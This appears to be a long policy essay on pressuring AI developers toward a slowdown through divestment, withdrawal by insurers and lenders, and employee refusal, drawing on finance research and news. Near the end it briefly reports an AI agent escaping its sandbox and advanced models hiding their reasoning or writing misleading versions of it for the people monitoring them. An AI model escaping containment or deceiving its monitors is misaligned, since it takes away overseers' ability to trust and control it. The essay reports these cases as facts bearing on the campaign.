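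On the same assumptions, with AI shares swinging 1.5 times as much as the others, the fund would finish within about 2.5 percentage points of the index in two years out of three. Exclusion policies end after a run of years behind the index. If AI shares returned 17% a year for five years and the others 7%, a $10 billion fund without AI would end up with $14.0 billion instead of $15.6 billion. Such a gap is plausible. *AI rally papers over a fragile market as old hedges stop working* (Randall, 2026) reports that the index provider FTSE Russell found in June that a very small group of stocks, almost all tied to AI, was producing the gains behind record share prices.

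The expected cost is much smaller than the possible cost, because nobody knows in advance whether AI shares will beat the others. If the market has priced both fairly, the fund loses only some diversification. Under the assumptions above, the remaining shares would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the whole market, so a fund taking the same risk would lose about 1% of the 6% premium. That is 6 or 7 basis points a year, or about $7 million for a $10 billion fund. In proportion to the money involved, this is more than the 3.9 basis points that divestment would add to the companies' cost of capital under the same assumptions.

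The fund also has to pay for the trades. TIAS, a Dutch business school, quotes Blake Grossman and William Sharpe's 1986 study of South African divestment, which put traditional transaction costs for a $1 billion portfolio at as little as 0.41% of its value. Trading large American shares is much cheaper now, so the cost of selling is a weak argument against divesting.

### What past exclusions did to prices

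Alcohol, tobacco and casino companies have faced investors' disapproval for decades, and their shares look cheap. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) compared these "sin" stocks in the United States with the stocks of similar companies, such as food and soft drink makers, from 1965 to 2006. The sin stocks returned 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points more per year, and investors valued them 15% to 20% lower relative to measures such as profits. Institutions held about 23% of their shares, compared with 28% for similar companies. Pension funds and universities avoided sin stocks, while mutual funds and independent advisers, a category that includes hedge funds, did not.

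An extra 2.5 percentage points, or 250 basis points, is more than 500 times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure. If Anthropic had sold its shares at a 17% discount, for about $69 instead of $83, it would have raised about $14 billion less, which would matter even to Anthropic. A fund that left out a fifth of the index would also lose half a point a year if that fifth returned an extra 2.5 points.

The two estimates are far apart because Berk and van Binsbergen assume that the investors who remain tolerate risk as well as those who left. Hong and Kacperczyk show that excluders with only 10% or 15% of wealth can cause large discounts if they are big, patient institutions and the remaining buyers are cautious individuals who demand a high return for the extra risk. These conditions fit a brewery or a casino better than an AI developer, whose remaining buyers would include Gulf state funds, hedge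 funds and its own suppliers.

The high returns may also have causes other than stigma. Tobacco companies faced lawsuits that could have ruined them and came through better than investors had feared. Without tobacco, the extra return falls to about 2.5 points a year, and Hong and Kacperczyk say it is difficult to get a statistically significant result if gambling companies are removed too. Such anomalies usually shrink after publication, but Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021) repeated the study with newer data in *Shunned Stocks and Market States* and did not see the premium shrink.

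The history of tobacco shares also shows why timing matters to a fund. Hong and Kacperczyk found that these shares trailed the market by about 3% a year between 1947 and 1965, or roughly 40% in all, while cigarettes were becoming disreputable. Scientists were linking smoking to cancer in those years, which would have hurt the shares even if nobody had thought smoking immoral. Still, a fund that sells before a stigma forms may avoid the fall, whereas one that sells afterwards gives up the high returns that follow.

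More direct tests have found very little effect. Berk and van Binsbergen studied companies that between 2002 and 2021 entered or left the FTSE4Good US index, which the largest social index fund tracks. They estimated that joining the index raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

The boycott of South Africa was the largest of its kind. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied what happened to share prices when legislators or shareholders announced pressure on companies that did business there, and when companies pulled out. They found little discernible effect on those companies or on South Africa's markets, which they attribute to South Africa being a very small part of the companies' business. The same explanation would apply to a boycott of Amazon over the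 chips it rents to developers, but hardly to a boycott of OpenAI, which has no business besides AI.

### Selling or voting

If selling does so little, a shareholder might do better to keep the shares and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where each company can pollute or pay to be clean, and each investor gives some weight, possibly zero, to other people's welfare. In the model, voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others, while selling does so only if everybody cares a great deal.

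A shareholder vote for a pause in training costs a diversified investor almost nothing. A saver with $100,000 in a world index fund owns about $3,400 of Microsoft. If the pause cut Microsoft's value by 5%, the saver would lose about $170, and someone with only a mild concern for others might accept that loss for a safer world. Divestment, by contrast, hurts the company only by lowering its share price, and selfish investors reverse part of that drop by buying the shares.

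The model assumes that the vote is binding and that shareholders can win it. At Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic the founders hold a majority of the votes, so for now the model applies to Microsoft and few other developers. It also assumes that everyone knows how much harm the company does. Shareholders may disagree about whether a pause would prevent a catastrophe or only let a rival take the lead, and some may vote against it however much they care about others.

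Broccardo and her colleagues find that when most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither usually works well. They also cite a review which found that divestment had little or no effect on the prices of publicly traded shares beyond the very short term, but can affect valuations in other kinds of investment. This suggests starting with private funding rounds, where there are fewer buyers. Berk and van Binsbergen are sceptical even there, because other investors will fund any project that looks profitable. They would rather see responsible investors fund valuable work that makes a loss, since nobody else will. For a fund worried about superintelligence, that could mean paying for independent safety testing.

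### When dearer capital makes a company worse

Divestment could backfire if it raised companies' cost of capital. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) examines how polluting companies respond to such an increase, using emissions data from more than 3,000 large companies between 2002 and 2020. It sorts the companies into five groups by emissions relative to revenue. When the cost of capital rose for the dirtiest group, their emissions rose too, by 6.2 tonnes per million dollars of sales for each percentage point increase in the cost of capital, according to Evidence Investor. The cleanest companies, such as insurers, hardly responded.

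The proposed explanation is that cleaner production costs money now and pays off later, while running the old plant brings in cash immediately, so a company worried about surviving sticks with the old plant. Hartzmark and Shue give the example of Martin Marietta, a building materials supplier that invested in new methods and cut its emissions per ton of cement from 0.84 tons in 2016 to 0.77 in 2019. If investors withheld money, the company could return to its old methods.

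An AI developer short of money might likewise cut safety research, shorten its tests or release a model before it was ready. But while a cement maker needs capital to become cleaner, an AI developer's most expensive project, and the slowest to pay off, is the next giant training run, which campaigners want to prevent. A developer under financial pressure might postpone that run and concentrate on selling the models it already has. Which effect would be larger probably depends on whether the company is merely economizing or close to failing.

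Hartzmark and Shue don't claim that divestment does more harm than good overall. Most of the changes in financing they studied were unrelated to ethical investors, and they take no position on how much such investors have raised companies' cost of capital. Critics of divestment would also find it hard to combine this result with Berk and van Binsbergen's, because if divestment adds only 1.8 basis points to a developer's cost of capital, it can't make the developer much more reckless.

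### Working through the law

Defenders of divestment can accept nearly all of this and reply that lowering the share price was never the aim. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013), Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury expected the direct effects to be small for oil and gas companies and somewhat larger for coal companies, whose shares are harder to sell. They note that over three decades, only about 80 of the more than 1,000 organizations and funds that might have divested from tobacco shares had substantially done so.

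They thought stigma was a much greater threat to the companies. In almost every campaign they reviewed, from tobacco and South Africa to Darfur and adult services, campaigners won laws restricting the stigmatized companies. Investors with no moral objection also sell if they come to expect such a law. The United States passed its Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act in 1986, even though share prices had barely reacted to the boycott.

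This route could matter more. If a strict law on superintelligence would halve Anthropic's value, and a campaign raises the chance of that law by one percentage point, the shares should fall by about 0.5%, more than twice the fall in the worked example. *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) makes a similar point with a simulated stock market, in which each investor values a fossil fuel company according to whether they expect a carbon policy to come into force. Investors who expect the policy count only the fuel that the company could still sell under it.

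The evidence for this reply is weaker than its logic. Public anger about apartheid or smoking could have produced both the divestment and the laws, in which case the laws might have come anyway. Ansar and his colleagues also overstate the effect of stigma on valuations. In 2013 investors valued the Russian oil company Rosneft at $88 billion and ExxonMobil at $407 billion, although Rosneft pumped slightly more oil. Ansar and his colleagues attribute the gap to the stigma of weak corporate governance. But the Russian state controlled Rosneft, so shareholders had reason to fear for their money whatever they thought of the company's reputation.

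Ansar and colleagues advise divesting funds to talk to the press about their decision, since most of the effect comes from raising public awareness and influencing officials. A small fund that explains its decision well could therefore do more than a large one that only adjusts its index.

### The owner of the whole market

There is also a selfish argument for restraint, which economists call universal ownership. If a company profits from polluting a river but costs the fishery downstream more, an investor who owns only the polluter gains, while one who owns both loses money. Broccardo and her colleagues don't dispute this argument, but they set it aside because they want to count harm to people who own no shares.

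A pension fund that tracks a world index comes about as close as an investor can to owning everything, so it should care whether AI companies endanger the rest of its portfolio. If AI companies make up a fifth of the fund and a slowdown would cut their value by 20%, the fund would lose 4%. Counting only money, it should still favour the slowdown if the chance of a catastrophe that destroyed the whole portfolio fell by more than 4 percentage points as a result. If the slowdown also cost other companies 5% of their value, because they would get useful AI later, the threshold would be about 8 points.

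If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate for human extinction, a slowdown would have to remove 40% of the risk in the first case and 80% in the second to be worthwhile. An investor who owned only Anthropic shares would lose 20%, so even eliminating a 10% risk would not make up for the loss. The founders and the pension fund could therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether to slow down.

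This argument measures extinction in money, which makes little sense when nobody would be left to draw a pension. It works better for a disaster that the fund's members would survive, such as a cyberattack that shut down banks and power grids for months. Each fund also pays for its whole campaign but gets only a small part of the benefit from a safer world, so it has a reason to leave the effort to others.

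Since selling doesn't protect a fund from the catastrophe, universal ownership is a better argument for voting and lobbying than for divestment. But a fund that has sold its AI shares would not lose money on them if AI development slowed, so its trustees may find it easier to call for a slowdown.

Exclusion could also leave pension fund members exposed if AI goes well for its owners and badly for workers. Many members depend on wages that superintelligence might push down or eliminate. AI shares would probably rise sharply in that case, so holding them is a kind of insurance. Trustees who sell should tell members that they are losing this insurance, particularly younger members, who have the most working years ahead.

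## Asking insurers and lenders to withdraw

An insurer can decline to renew a policy without announcing it and, unlike a fund selling its shares, doesn't need a buyer. The customer then has to find another insurer before the old policy runs out, usually within a year. Loans also have deadlines, because a builder needs the money before work starts and must repay or refinance it on a set day. Millions of people can buy a share, but few firms can write a very large policy or loan, so each refusal significantly reduces the customer's options.

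### What happened to coal

Insure Our Future, a coalition of campaign groups, has pressed insurers to abandon the fossil fuel industry. Peter Bosshard, who wrote one of its reports, told Fortune (2022) that insurance is the industry's "Achilles heel". The coalition's *2021 Scorecard* (2021) counts 35 insurers that had withdrawn cover from coal since 2017, up from 23 a year earlier. These insurers held 14.3% of the market for primary insurance, which ordinary companies buy, and 54.5% of the market for reinsurance, which insurers buy to protect themselves against very large claims. The coalition also reported "soaring premiums" and longer searches for cover, but insurance contracts are private, so outsiders can't easily check how much premiums rose.

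Many insurers' coal policies were weak. At the end of 2019, 13 of the 30 insurers graded by Insure Our Future had restricted coal, but only three of them limited cover for existing production in any way. Big European insurers still covered 30% of American coal output in 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

The best evidence comes from *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2025), which uses insurance certificates of American coal mines obtained through freedom of information requests. The certificates name every insurer of each mine. In the July 2026 version, insurers that adopted a coal policy cut the number of mines they covered by 16%, and the tonnage by 66%, compared with insurers that did not.

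A typical mine had about two insurers at a time, so the researchers could compare how different insurers treated the same mine. This helped them separate the effect of an insurer's policy from changes in the mine's risk, because a mine that had become more dangerous would have lost its other insurers too. After an insurer adopted a policy, the chance that it still covered a given mine fell by 12.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 41%.

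Other insurers replaced only about two thirds of the relationships that ended. Mines that started with an insurer that later adopted a policy became 2.8 percentage points more likely to close, compared with an average closure rate of 11%. For mines that lost an insurer after counting replacements, the estimated increase was about 12 points. Closures were no more common among mines with bad safety records, which also suggests that the insurers were reacting to pressure rather than accidents.

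Some of these results would not carry over to AI. American coal mines must have insurance to operate, so a mine that can't find any has to close. No general law requires a frontier developer to insure against what its models might do. Insurers also gave up very little by leaving coal, since their total premiums didn't change after they adopted a policy against it.

A determined owner can pay for a project itself when lenders refuse, as Adani did with its Carmichael coal mine in Queensland. Adani first planned to dig up to 60 million tonnes a year at a cost of A$16.5 billion. Australia's four biggest banks declined to lend or adopted policies that ruled the mine out, and dozens of insurers eventually said they wouldn't cover it. In November 2018 Adani announced that it would fund a much smaller mine itself, at about A$2 billion, and it shipped its first coal at the end of 2021. The campaign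 against the mine can take part of the credit for the delay and the smaller size, though coal prices had also fallen since Adani made its plans.

### Why the alliances broke up

In 2021 insurers formed the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance under the United Nations and promised to bring the emissions of the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050. Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, also under the United Nations, the same year and made the same promise for their lending. Munich Re left the insurers' alliance in March 2023, saying that working together exposed it to antitrust risk, and Zurich soon followed. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members to question whether the alliance was legal. Most of the large members left within weeks, and the insurers' alliance closed in 2024.

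The bankers' alliance lasted slightly longer, until October 2025. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. They left partly because of antitrust law, but also to keep their oil and gas customers and avoid a fight with the new administration.

American antitrust law can treat an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott, but a company that decides alone is usually free to refuse. Some of the insurers' own restrictions continued after the alliance ended. Allianz, a founding member, still refused stand-alone cover for thermal coal mines in 2025. A campaign on superintelligence should therefore write to each insurer and bank separately and never ask them to coordinate their answers.

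### Disapproval and losses nobody can price

Carradori and her colleagues distinguish an insurer's actuarial reasons for refusing a company, which concern the losses it expects to pay, from its worry about upsetting customers, investors and the public. An insurer that refuses for the second reason is acting on stigma and would turn down the business even at a profitable premium. An insurer that can't estimate the loss might accept if it got a higher premium, a lower coverage limit or better information.

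Nearly all of insurers' refusals to cover AI so far seem to be about unpredictable losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told regulators in Illinois to expect more claims over generative AI. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* attributes the requests to fear of correlated losses. A fault in one model that thousands of companies use could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

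Insurers also have little history of AI losses to work from. EconoFact compares AI to cyber risk, where insurers lacked reliable data on past losses and the attacks kept changing. Insurers first covered cyber losses by accident under older policies, then excluded them, and then sold separate cyber policies. Fenwick, a law firm, thinks AI is following a similar path. If it is right, the exclusions are a stage in building a market for AI insurance, and campaigners who call them a moral judgment will look mistaken when the new policies go on sale. Campaigners can still fairly cite the exclusions to support the charge that AI companies are reckless, since insurers don't yet know how to price the risk.

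### What the exclusions cover

Most American insurers build their policies from standard wordings. The main supplier is ISO, part of the data company Verisk, and in January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives their scope:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) from a general liability policy.
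- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and finished work.

Insurers can choose whether to add these clauses. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, didn't know how many insurers were using them. He argued that without exclusions some insurers would drop customers altogether.

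None of the three forms mentions frontier models, superintelligence or model training. They apply after generative AI has harmed someone, and they will mostly affect ordinary businesses, such as a hotel whose chatbot defames a guest. They would exclude claims for deaths in a catastrophe, but a standard liability policy often pays only about a million dollars per incident, so it already offered almost no protection against one.

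W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies more directly to frontier developers, because it covers developing AI as well as using it. Berkley wrote it for policies that protect directors and officers, professional firms and people who manage pension plans. If shareholders sued a frontier developer's directors over a disaster, directors with this clause in their policy would have to pay for their own defence or rely on the company. Directors are hard to recruit without cover, so this exclusion might matter more to a developer than the ISO forms if many insurers copied it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already told investors its directors' insurance is getting more expensive.

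The developers already carry most of their own risk. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry didn't have enough capacity to cover companies that make models. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and some of the indemnities it has signed, which are promises to cover another party's losses, have no upper limit.

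Some experts would rather have insurers keep covering AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, argues against blanket exclusions. An insurer with money at stake can demand tests and inspect the results, whereas one that has excluded AI has no reason to ask. A policy that requires outside checks may therefore be more useful than a refusal to a campaign that wants those checks, though it would be less useful to people who want development to stop.

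### How data centres and chips are financed

The largest cloud companies used to pay for their buildings mostly out of profits, but they now borrow a growing share of the money, mainly by selling bonds. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) puts their bond sales at just over $100 billion in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects more than $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. Including chipmakers and data centre operators, the sector is borrowing more than the British government.

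Estimates of the cloud companies' investment this year range from about $600 billion to $710 billion, so their $305 billion in bonds would cover at most about half of it. Even if a lenders' boycott forced them to pay a full percentage point more on all of those bonds, the extra interest would be about $3 billion a year, or half a percent of what they are spending. Most of the bonds issued in 2025 run for more than five years, and lenders can't demand early repayment because they disapprove of what a company is doing.

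A second method keeps the debt off the company's books. A cloud company and some investors set up a separate company to build a data centre. The cloud company takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing power, and often guarantees part of the data centre's value. The new company borrows against those promises, mostly from private credit funds, which are non-bank funds that lend investors' money. Banks also provide it with funding lines. At Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, for example, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The bond manager Pimco bought most of the $27 billion of debt.

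Lenders also accept chips as security. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, borrowed billions of dollars against its Nvidia chips from lenders led by Blackstone and Magnetar. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so these loans tend to be shorter and the borrower has to return to lenders sooner.

The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments come to just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) lists leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans among them. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank is worried about losses and takes no view on whether anyone should build superintelligence. But the opacity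 is a problem for campaigners, who may not know which funds hold a particular site's debt until after the deal closes.

Some investors are already turning down AI investments because they hold too many. Monte Tarbox, who runs investments for New York City's pension system, recently refused to join a private equity fund with large AI holdings, according to 赵's *如何回避AI？*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The same article cites an estimate by the investment firm Apollo that AI-related companies account for nearly half of this year's new investment-grade bonds. That group is much wider than the Bank's hyperscalers, and Apollo may be counting only American bonds. A bond fund that excluded Apollo's whole group would struggle to stay diversified, so a rule for lenders should name developers and the sites reserved for them.

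### Who could stop a project

Insurers already can't fully cover the biggest data centers. S&P Global Ratings expects some to be worth $20 billion to $30 billion each (*Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*). Snape's *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* reports that Munich Re will risk about $250 million on one building project, so $10 billion of cover would take 40 or more insurers. An S&P analyst said in ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of such a campus.

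Insurers now set their limits by the largest loss they think likely, such as a tornado hitting part of the site. Lenders would prefer cover for the full value but have often lent without it. This is bad news for a campaign, because the industry has learned to build with much less insurance than it would like. The insurance broker Willis doesn't accept that there is a shortage. Its Alastair Swift told InsuranceERM (2026) that "the capacity is there" for customers who analyse their risks properly.

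The table shows who could refuse at each point and what would probably follow.

| What the project needs | When | Who could refuse | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold by a hyperscaler | At each sale | Thousands of bond investors | Slightly higher interest |
| Loans for a single site | Before building, and at refinancing | A few credit funds and large banks | Delay, worse terms, perhaps cancellation |
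| Construction insurance | Before building | Brokers, large insurers, reinsurers | Delay where lenders insist on cover |
| Insurance against a borrower's default | Before the loan | A small group of specialist insurers | Banks lend less |
| Liability cover for the developer | Every year | Most insurers already limit it | The developer carries the risk itself |

For construction cover, the brokers may be the best people to approach, since they assemble the groups of insurers that share the risk of a large site. Aon's arrangement offers up to $3.5 billion, Marsh's $2.7 billion and Willis's about $3 billion. If lenders insisted on $5 billion of cover, a builder would need two of these arrangements. Any two would be enough on paper, but the combined cover could be smaller than the sum because some of the same insurers probably back more than one. The property insurer FM offers some clients up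 to $5 billion on its own, but Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* reports that reinsurers back this cover. A refusal by three or four large reinsurers could therefore affect all of these arrangements at once, and reinsurers led the retreat from coal.

Specialist insurers also protect lenders against a borrower's default. Marsh's Alex Wolfson says these insurers are starting to reach their limits on data centres, according to Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*. A bank that can't pass on some of the risk may have to stop lending to the sector once it reaches its own limit. Shame may not work on these insurers because few people have heard of them, but they have less spare capacity than anyone else in the table.

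The projects most vulnerable to a lender's or insurer's withdrawal are sites that smaller companies build with borrowed money for an AI developer like OpenAI, but one refusal is seldom enough to stop them. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not back a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle was to run for OpenAI. Oracle replied that the site's developer had picked another partner and that the talks were on schedule.

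Most coal policies exempted existing mines. The same exemption would do less harm here, because most of the computing power that campaigners fear doesn't exist yet. An insurer or lender could agree not to insure or finance new sites reserved for training models above a computing threshold, and to apply the same rule when an old loan comes up for refinancing. It would have to ask who the tenant is and what the chips are for, but landlords may not know, and a site built for answering customers' questions can often train models too.

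### Self-insurance, suppliers and the state

The largest companies can insure themselves if insurers withdraw. ExxonMobil and Chevron have long insured their own deepwater projects when the market ran out of cover, and hyperscalers do the same through captives, which are insurance companies that cover their own parent. OpenAI has discussed setting one up. In October, Anthropic had enough cash to pay its $1.5 billion settlement about 87 times. Self-insurance ties up money that could buy chips, but nobody makes a developer set aside enough for a catastrophe. Pushing insurers out may therefore leave victims with less money to claim and the developer with one fewer outsider checking its work.

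If banks withdrew, chip companies could lend instead, as Broadcom already offers to do for Anthropic. Campaigners can reply that a chipmaker can lend only so much and puts its own shareholders at risk by doing so. More lending by chipmakers would also increase the circular financing that worries the Bank of England, which could persuade regulators to intervene for their own reasons.

If insurers withdraw, governments may cover AI companies instead. In the 1950s American insurers could offer only about $60 million of cover for a nuclear power station, far less than an accident might cost. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of private insurance. A government that thinks superintelligence vital to its security could easily do the same for AI, so campaigners who publicize the insurance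 gap should also say that they oppose filling it with public money.

Insurers also have much more to lose than they did with coal. S&P expects data centres to bring in $10 billion of new premiums in 2026, about twice what insurers earn from the world's airlines and aircraft. Swiss Re thinks the total could reach $24.2 billion by 2030. An insurance executive who turned down that business over superintelligence would have to justify the decision to shareholders, and rivals would be willing to take the customers.

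### Whether refusing a lawful business is an abuse

Critics of "debanking" object on principle to banks dropping customers for lawful activities. Banks operate under public licences, the state protects their deposits, and people and companies can hardly function without an account. Critics therefore argue that a bank that drops such a customer is using a public privilege to enforce private opinions. Activists who welcome a bank's decision to drop an AI company may also see another bank drop a gun shop, an abortion clinic or an environmental charity.

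Defenders of refusal say that nobody is entitled to a $10 billion loan, and that lenders have always chosen borrowers partly by reputation. Criticism of refusal applies much more strongly to closing a company's accounts than to declining to finance a project. A campaign that asked banks to stop financing training sites, but not to cut off payroll or payments, would avoid most of it. The criticism doesn't apply where a legislature has banned the financing, as some have for cluster munitions.

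In the United States, the critics have had official backing since 7 August 2025, when Trump signed the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), regulators must not promote policies that let financial institutions deny services over "political beliefs, religious beliefs, or lawful business activities", and must remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and manuals. Bank examiners could previously fault a bank for having customers who might damage its reputation, which was one way stigma could affect a borrower through government supervision. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the order affects more institutions than an earlier "fair access" rule, which the Biden administration had put on hold.

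The order is aimed at the regulators of banks, savings associations and credit unions. It misses many of the firms that finance data centres, because American states regulate insurers, and private credit funds and bondholders mostly fall outside the order. A bank can still turn down a developer because it doubts that the developer will repay, but giving superintelligence as the reason would be risky, particularly in states with their own laws against boycotts. American banks that share the campaigners' objections will probably say that they are worried about credit, which puts no stigma on the developer.

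## Asking employees to refuse

A developer can usually replace a lender, but few people know how to train a frontier model. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta was offering some of OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. The companies' total workforces are also small. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints LinkedIn counts from July 2026 of 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind, and many of them work in sales, law or support.

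Staff can also speak publicly about what happens inside their company. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, his accusation was harder to dismiss because Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed with him. Their colleague Samuel Marks said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). This is one person's impression, but outsiders could not have offered it.

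When an engineer quits, the company loses the work they would have done. But if the engineer joins a rival, the industry loses nothing. Coxon left AI altogether, unlike most people who change jobs.

### Project Maven

The best-known successful refusal of this kind was at Google in 2018. The company had quietly taken a Pentagon contract in September 2017 for Project Maven, which used AI to classify objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it only in late February. By May, nearly 4,000 of them had signed an internal petition and about a dozen were resigning, according to Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018). The signatories were about 5% of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent, Alphabet.

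Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the Project Maven contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). They also warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent" (Silicon UK, *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*). One employee who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend Google to anyone, and had then wondered why they still worked there.

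On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Days later Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. The principles also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, but Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as training and cybersecurity. The staff had asked for more. Google had described Maven as non-offensive, so the new principles would not clearly have forbidden it.

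The concession also cost Google little. The Intercept (2018) revealed that Google expected Maven, a $9 million contract, to grow to $250 million a year, which was still only about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google deleted the promises on weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika on the "global competition" for leadership in AI.

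### The letters of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human oversight. In February employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to refuse those uses as well (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The letter began with about 225 signatures and grew to nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

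The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours later. At least one senior employee resigned from OpenAI, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Pressure from staff contributed to this, as did pressure from customers, but the Pentagon still got OpenAI's models.

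Google's employees tried again in April, when more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified work because Google could not monitor how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet (The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). Google signed the contract anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

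Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former staff why the protest had failed this time. They blamed layoffs, which have made people more nervous about their jobs, and Google's decision after Maven to close many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some employees had not heard of the letter. Google had also seen what the Pentagon did to Anthropic, and since OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, it could say it was only doing what its rivals did.

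In July 1,224 employees of AI companies signed the largest letter of the year, "Pacing the Frontier", which made a smaller request. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask employers to slow down yet. Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz reprints an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) on the day of publication, 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous. That is a lot for a letter that two of the main employers supported, and suggests that some employees think even approved criticism could hurt them.

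Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development to stop. He thought the letter was "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks it had to be, because a blunter letter would have lost signatures.

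Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which found that no developer thought it could slow down alone. OpenAI paused some work in September, but that was after an agent escaped from its sandbox, so the letter probably had little influence on the decision. The letter can help politicians who want to legislate, but it was not a refusal, because nobody threatened to stop working.

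### What insiders told Axios

In November more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. These models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

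The staff had no common request. Some thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to keep the best models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company announced anything new in response. Campaigners can't use the report as a staff survey, because its sources are anonymous and the number of employees meant by "many" is unknown.

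Anthropic was already using an unreleased system called "Model 2" heavily for coding and other work in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model can still help build its successor. Employees who want to prevent superintelligence would therefore need to refuse to train such models or to let them run research, not merely object to selling them.

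### What a disreputable employer pays

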